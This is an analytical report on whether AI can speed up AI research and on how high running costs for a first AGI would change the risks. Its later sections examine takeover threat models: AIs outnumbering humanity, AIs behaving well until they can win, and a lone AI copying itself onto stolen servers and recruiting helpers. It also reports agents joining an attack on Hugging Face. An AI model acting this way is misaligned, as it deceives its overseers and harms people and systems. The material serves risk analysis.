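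The exponent of 0.3 is an assumption that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experiments in AI research was inconclusive. Capable copies could also get more out of each experiment, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the *TasteVal* tests.

OpenAI evidently considers agents worth the computing power they use. In July 2026, it reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though it didn't say what the share was.

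Chips are scarce enough that OpenAI's researchers don't leave them idle for long. In August, new security rules restricted work on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allocated to Astra-class models then fell by 59% in one week across the training workloads it analysed. About 85% of that capacity went to other models in the same week.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

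Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep AI progress accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They measure a model's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their rough calculation goes as follows:

1. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed to train a model of given ability by a factor of about three each year. Research effort also roughly tripled each year, so progress at this pace seems to need effort that keeps tripling.
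2. Making training three times as efficient raises a model's score by about 7 points.
3. If each point raised research effort by about 15%, 7 points would nearly triple it. AI would then supply the growth in effort by itself.

The paper compares two of Anthropic's models to see how close AI is to this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI for software engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, 7 points multiply research effort by only 1.8, and the rest of the tripling has to come from more people and more chips.

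Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high. Making researchers more productive also doesn't increase total effort in proportion, because that effort includes experiments.

The rate may also be higher now than it was on average. If half of the fourfold gain, a doubling, came with the last four points, the recent rate would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Two of the paper's authors, who work at METR, call the calculation "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026). They think there are good reasons why an acceleration might not last, but they can't rule out a long and rapid one.

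AI might also help with only some parts of the research. If the cost of training is split equally between two processes and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve accounts for most of the cost. Some better algorithms may also help only in larger training runs, in which case a lab would need more chips to benefit from them.

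Even a lasting acceleration might be narrow. AI is best at tasks where a computer can check the result quickly, such as making code run faster. It could become much better at these while improving more slowly at the other work the economy depends on. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### What developers have got done with AI

Software, where people have used AI agents most, is the best place to check how much extra work turns into extra results. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared the number of commits, or individual saved changes, made by developers who adopted AI tools and by similar developers who didn't. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers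 also used interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work on their own.

Much less of the gain reached users. The business school MIT Sloan reports that the same developers started 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. App stores received more new apps, but total app use didn't rise.

By Amdahl's law, a 2.8-fold increase in coding would raise releases by 30% if coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, below the range that Besiroglu's estimate implies. Their figure comes from software development with the tools of the time, and could differ for other work or for an AI that can also design, test and sell the product.

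Review is one of the human steps that slow work down. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied 802 developers at a company that wanted to double its output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

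If these figures cover the same period, people reviewed about 1.6 times as many changes as before, and the number that no person reviewed rose about sixfold. Changes written by AI took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to being merged into the shared code. The company therefore kept up mainly by letting more code go through without human review. Whether that was a real gain depends on how many mistakes got through, and those may take months to appear.

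AI review also creates work. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. The study found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up with AI-written code.

Estimates for programmers as a whole are much smaller. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) examined 30 million commits by 160,000 developers and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised output by only 3.6%. That figure includes people who hardly used AI, and it probably reflects older tools than the agents that produced the 180% increase.

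Agent use by OpenAI's own researchers is more relevant to AI progress. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents, at customer prices, and that the top tenth each used more than $7,000. The investor Tunguz (2026) puts the median in late March at $14. For every eight-hour day of human work, OpenAI's research organization ran agents for the equivalent of 3.1 working days.

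The 3.1 days measure how long agents ran, which comes to about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. They don't measure how much the agents achieved, so they don't show that OpenAI now gets four times as much research done. OpenAI doesn't publish how much human work an agent does in an hour.

The spending figures allow a rough estimate of how much work an agent would need to do to pay for itself. If the top tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% at least $600, the average is at least $940. Dividing that by 25 hours gives at least $38 for each hour an agent runs. If an engineer costs $120 an hour, the agent has to do about 20 minutes' worth of the engineer's work in each of those hours. OpenAI's actual costs are presumably below the prices it charges customers, which would reduce the amount of work needed.

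OpenAI's other measures point to real but limited gains. Researchers each ran more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but OpenAI also had many more chips, so agents may not explain the whole increase. Agents succeeded more often than before at tasks of most lengths, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little of the high-level planning. OpenAI believes that agents are speeding up its research, but it doesn't expect overall progress to increase as much as these measures. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and computing power to become a tighter limit.

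So far, AI's effects are hard to find in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

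## What changes if the first AGI costs more to run than a person?

An AGI could match a skilled person at every intellectual task and still change little at first, because most employers would have no reason to run it while people did the same work for less. Toby Ord thinks the first AGI may be this expensive, and that researchers and governments could use the time before it becomes affordable to prepare. How much the delay would help depends on how long it lasts and which danger they are preparing for.

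### Ord's argument

Ord set out the argument in February 2025, in his essay for Forethought:

1. Developers had made models more capable mainly by training larger ones. By late 2024, according to press reports, models much larger than GPT-4 were bringing only modest gains.
2. Developers then turned to inference scaling, which adds to the cost of every use.
3. If the last steps to human level come from inference, the first AGI may cost more than the wages of the people it could replace, and its developer will have enough chips for relatively few copies.
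4. For a while, then, the AGI would exist without transforming society. Safety researchers could study it, and world leaders could watch it work.

The first step is the most open to dispute. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord's main example was GPT-4.5, which he said OpenAI had trained with ten times as much computation as GPT-4, launched quietly and planned to retire within months. He acknowledged that not everyone agrees that progress from training has slowed. His estimate of where it might stall has also risen. In the essay, he imagines training stuck at about the level of GPT-4, but in his GovAI report on inference scaling, written eight months later, he puts the limit at about GPT-5.

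Ord argues that if an AI did human-level work for 10 cents an hour, companies would immediately try to give it all kinds of jobs, but that at $10,000 an hour the same AI might have hardly any effect at first.

If the first AGI were expensive to run, the pace of change would depend on how fast the price fell. Ord describes the price dropping from $10,000 an hour to $5,000, $2,000 and then $1,000, with new groups of customers starting to use the AGI at each step. People usually imagine instead that the world changes when a company finishes training an AGI and releases it.

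A few buyers would pay for AGI even at its early prices. Ord suggests that if a superhuman AI cost $1 million an hour, a six-hour demonstration at the UN General Assembly could be worth the $6 million, because delegates could test the AI themselves and see what was coming. Safety researchers would need many more hours, but 1,000 hours with an AGI at $10,000 an hour would cost $10 million.

Spending more to run a model gives only a limited preview of future AI. Ord says that developers have to train a model to stay coherent each time they want it to reason for ten times as long, so nobody can see what the AI of the 2030s will be like by running today's model at a million times the usual cost. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, adds that the design of AI systems may change in the meantime. A cheaper successor could have the same abilities as the expensive AGI but be trained differently, so what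 researchers learned about the first system's motives might not apply to the second.

Prices might also stop falling while AGI is still too expensive for almost every task. Wiblin thinks efficiency could improve a lot, since the human brain uses so much less energy than current models. Ord agrees, but suspects that such gains would take a breakthrough rather than further refinement of language models.

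### Theft, unequal access and regulation

High running costs would also make a model less worth stealing. A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model. The theft saves 99% of the total cost if training accounts for that share, but only 1% if running the model accounts for the other 99%. People who download open models, a position Ord describes as "bring your own compute", also avoid only the training cost.

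*Scaling inference*, a January 2025 LessWrong post, also argues that high running costs reduce the danger from theft. It predicts that terrorist groups would lack the money and chips to get much work out of a stolen model. If one country stole a model from another, the country with more chips would still get more out of it. But a model that gets more of its capability from inference can be smaller than an equally capable one that relies on training, and a smaller file is easier to smuggle out of a data centre.

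Ord is more cautious about theft in his GovAI report than in his essay. The report revises his earlier view and is not independent support for it. He writes that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the value of stolen weights, but makes an important exception for attackers who need only a few answers. Someone seeking the information needed to obtain a chemical or biological weapon could spend heavily on each question. At $10,000 an hour, 50 hours of work would cost $500,000, which a state could easily pay. Inference scaling would also make more models capable enough for such an attacker.

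A thief can also keep the weights until chips get cheaper. A model that is hardly worth stealing when it costs $10,000 an hour to run would be very valuable at $10.

Ord expects access to AI to become less equal. For a time, anyone could get the best available system for $20 a month, but OpenAI then introduced a tier at ten times the price for customers who wanted more inference. He worries less about rich customers than about AI companies and their governments, which could privately run a model with a million times the usual inference.

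Outsiders would find such use hard to detect. By Ord's rough estimate, an answer that uses a million times the usual inference takes a billion tokens, only a ten-thousandth of the number used to train a model like GPT-4. A company could therefore get superhuman advice on a few important decisions without visibly changing how much computation it used.

Competition might be stronger, though. A few firms often dominate software because a program costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy. If every use of an AI costs a substantial amount, the leading company can't cheaply serve the whole market, and smaller firms have a better chance. Wiblin expects chip makers to get more of the profit in that case.

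Inference scaling also causes problems for laws that use training computation to identify potentially dangerous models. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. Ord estimates that a model trained with only 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference. He argues that this threatens to break the whole approach. The GovAI report says only that it complicates the approach, because the most capable models will probably still have had a great deal of training. It advises regulators to judge a model by what it can do with a large inference budget, which the EU's code of practice already requires developers to consider.

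Governments would also learn less from watching the largest data centres. Training works best with all the chips in one place, but a company can spread inference over many sites.

### Why the warning could be short or never come

The advance warning depends on users paying for the extra inference. Developers may instead use that inference to train cheaper models. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Gwern, who argues that much of the point of a reasoning model like o1 is to generate training data for the next model. Customers of the next model don't have to pay for the reasoning that produced the data.

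Ord also considers a much less reassuring possibility, in which the expensive stage takes place inside the company and outsiders first encounter the AGI as a cheap product. The AI Act requires oversight only once a company puts a model on the EU market. Because the public wouldn't have been able to try the earlier versions, Ord expects less regulation and a more abrupt shock. He therefore wants governments to make companies disclose what their internal models can do and how they plan to improve them.

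AlphaGo Zero shows how fast an AI can improve in a narrow field by repeatedly learning from its own searches. After 36 hours of training, it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. The GovAI report notes that no developer is known to have done the same with a language model, and gives this as a reason for doubt.

Even if users pay for the inference, the price may not stay high for long. Redwood Research, in its reply to Ord's cost estimates, accepts that the first human-level AI may cost more than human labour but expects cheap versions to follow soon after. It also suspects that most of the progress in 2025 did not come from models making good use of much more inference relative to what a human would cost for the same task, except for some of the advances behind AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical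 Olympiad. Epoch AI also expects the high costs to be temporary.

By the time expert-level AI is cheap, a more capable AI may already exist. Suppose a company spends $10 million an hour on computing, and its first AGI matches a top expert and costs $10,000 an hour to run. The company can run 1,000 copies. Two years later, the same AGI costs $100 an hour, so the company can run 90,000 copies for $9 million an hour. With the remaining $1 million an hour, it can run 100 copies that each use 100 times as much computation as the others.

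By Ord's rule of thumb, a hundredfold increase in inference is worth about 25 times as much training. If the models can make good use of that much inference, those 100 copies may be far more capable than any person. Strongly superhuman AI could therefore exist in small numbers by the time expert-level AI is plentiful, and researchers who had spent two years studying the expert-level system would have little experience with the stronger one. *Scaling inference* concludes that, for the first generation of AGI, speed and numbers are less of a worry than before, and superior quality of thought is slightly more of one.

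### What each argument about catastrophe needs

Arguments that AGI could cause a catastrophe or severe disruption differ in how many copies of the AGI they require and how cheap those copies must be. A hundredfold increase in running costs would therefore weaken some of these arguments much more than others.

| Argument | What it needs | With running costs 100 times as high |
|---|---|---|
| AIs overpower humanity by numbers | Hundreds of millions of copies | A few million copies at first, with slower growth |
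| Mass job loss | A cost ratio below 1 in many jobs | Delayed, and the best-paid work goes first |
| Automated AI research | More copies than the few thousand human researchers, plus chips for experiments | Still possible, but with a smaller gain in speed |
| A decisive discovery or cyberattack | A few copies of a very capable AI | Little change for a state or a large company |

### Overpowering humanity by numbers

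Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that AIs could overpower humanity even if they were no more capable than people. He leaves aside whether they would want to. He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization over the internet. The AIs could earn money, recruit human allies, obtain property and servers that nobody could easily shut down, and develop weapons there.

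To get his figure of several hundred million copies, he assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used in training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 317 million years), or about 317 million copies for one year.

If each copy needed 100 times as much computation, the same total computation would run about 3.2 million copies for a year. That is roughly the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves, but less than 0.1% of the world's working-age population. The argument that AIs would win because they rival humanity in numbers would therefore not hold at first.

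The GovAI report points out that the owner could also keep the same number of copies and run each more slowly. Amodei describes millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. If each task needed 100 times as much computation, the same copies would work at 0.1 to 1 times human speed.

Karnofsky expects the population of AI copies to grow after the first day, because copies could earn money to rent more chips. Whether they could depends on how much each copy costs to run at first. On Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, an H100 performs about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, enough for about 2.4 of Karnofsky's copies. At $2 an hour per chip, each copy would cost about 83 cents an hour. A copy that earned $120 in an hour could pay for about 145 more hours of work.

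If the cost rose a hundredfold, the copy would cost $83 an hour, and the same $120 would pay for only 1.4 hours. The population could still grow, but far more slowly. A copy that originally cost $2 an hour would now cost $200, and ordinary work would no longer pay for any growth. These figures use 2025 chips and prices, while Karnofsky imagined an AI arriving around 2036, when computing will probably be cheaper.

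*Scaling inference* argues that Karnofsky's scenario is much less plausible if the first AGIs are as expensive to run as o3 was on visual puzzles. But the price of solving those puzzles soon fell sharply, so the protection from high costs could be brief.

Wiblin also finds high costs somewhat reassuring. He says the world might not at first have enough chips to run as many copies as a rebellion would need, and the AI would probably realise this. However, this limit could also make the early period less useful for safety research. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs mostly behave well until they have a real chance of winning. An AI that knew it was too expensive to run in the numbers needed to win would have the same reason to behave well, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do once it became cheap to run.

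Karnofsky also thinks a world that deliberately kept human-level AI scarce would still be dangerous. He describes it, in a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, as having "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could break into enough servers to copy itself, recruit a few people, and use what they earned together to rent more computing power. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, it would take about 40 H100s to run instead of less than half of one, so the AI would have to take over far more hardware and would be easier to notice. But it wouldn't pay for the hardware it stole, so running costs above human wages wouldn't by themselves stop it from spreading.

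AI agents have already acted in large numbers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in which about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part.

### Jobs and AI research

Mass job loss depends on cost more directly than the other dangers do. Redwood estimated the ratio of AI cost to human cost at 0.03. If the AI cost a hundred times more, the ratio would rise to 3, and most employers would keep their staff. But an AI with a ratio of 0.005 would still do the work for half the human cost after the same increase.

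As an expensive AGI became cheaper, it would undercut the best-paid people first. If it started at $10,000 an hour and its cost fell tenfold a year, it would become cheaper than a $400-an-hour lawyer after about 1.4 years and cheaper than a $40-an-hour bookkeeper a year later. Governments would have more time to respond than if the AGI cost 10 cents an hour from the start and undercut both immediately.

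AI research needs relatively few copies of an AGI. If each copy cost a hundred times more to run, the 7 million digital workers that Denain and colleagues estimated OpenAI's chips could support would fall to 70,000, still about seven times the combined staff of the leading AI companies in 2025.

The copies would also take chips away from experiments. Denain and colleagues' figures imply that one digital worker needs about 0.07 of a chip, and a hundredfold increase in running cost would raise that to 7 chips. In the earlier example, a lab with 1,000 researchers switches 30,000 of its 100,000 chips from experiments to copies. On the same assumptions, its research would go 4.8 times as fast at the lower running cost, but only 1.3 times as fast at the higher one.

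A lab might use AGI even if it cost more than human researchers. If AGI cost $360 for each hour of human work it did, a year's work by the equivalent of 5,000 researchers would cost $3.6 billion, three times as much as paying people $120 an hour. A company that couldn't find another 5,000 good researchers might still pay that, particularly if the AGI copies could find ways to make themselves cheaper to run. Their research could then shorten the period in which high costs protect against the other dangers.

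### A single discovery or attack

Running costs are a much weaker obstacle for a group that needs only one discovery or one successful cyberattack. Suppose the work takes ten copies 500 hours each. That costs $5,000 at $1 an hour and $500,000 at $100 an hour. The increase would put the attack out of reach of most individuals and many criminal groups, but a state or a large company could easily afford it. If each attempt had only a 1% chance of success, the expected cost of one success at the $100 rate would be $50 million, which is small next to a military budget.

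Unlike a state, an AI acting for its own purposes would have to obtain computing power without its owner noticing. This would be harder the more chips each copy needed.

High running costs could favour an attacker over a defender. An attacker may need to find only one flaw in one computer system, while a defender has to check every system. Suppose it takes 1,000 hours of AI work to check one system thoroughly, and an organisation has 1,000 systems. At $1 an hour, the organisation could check them all for $1 million. At $100 an hour, it would need $100 million, while an attacker could search a single system for $100,000.
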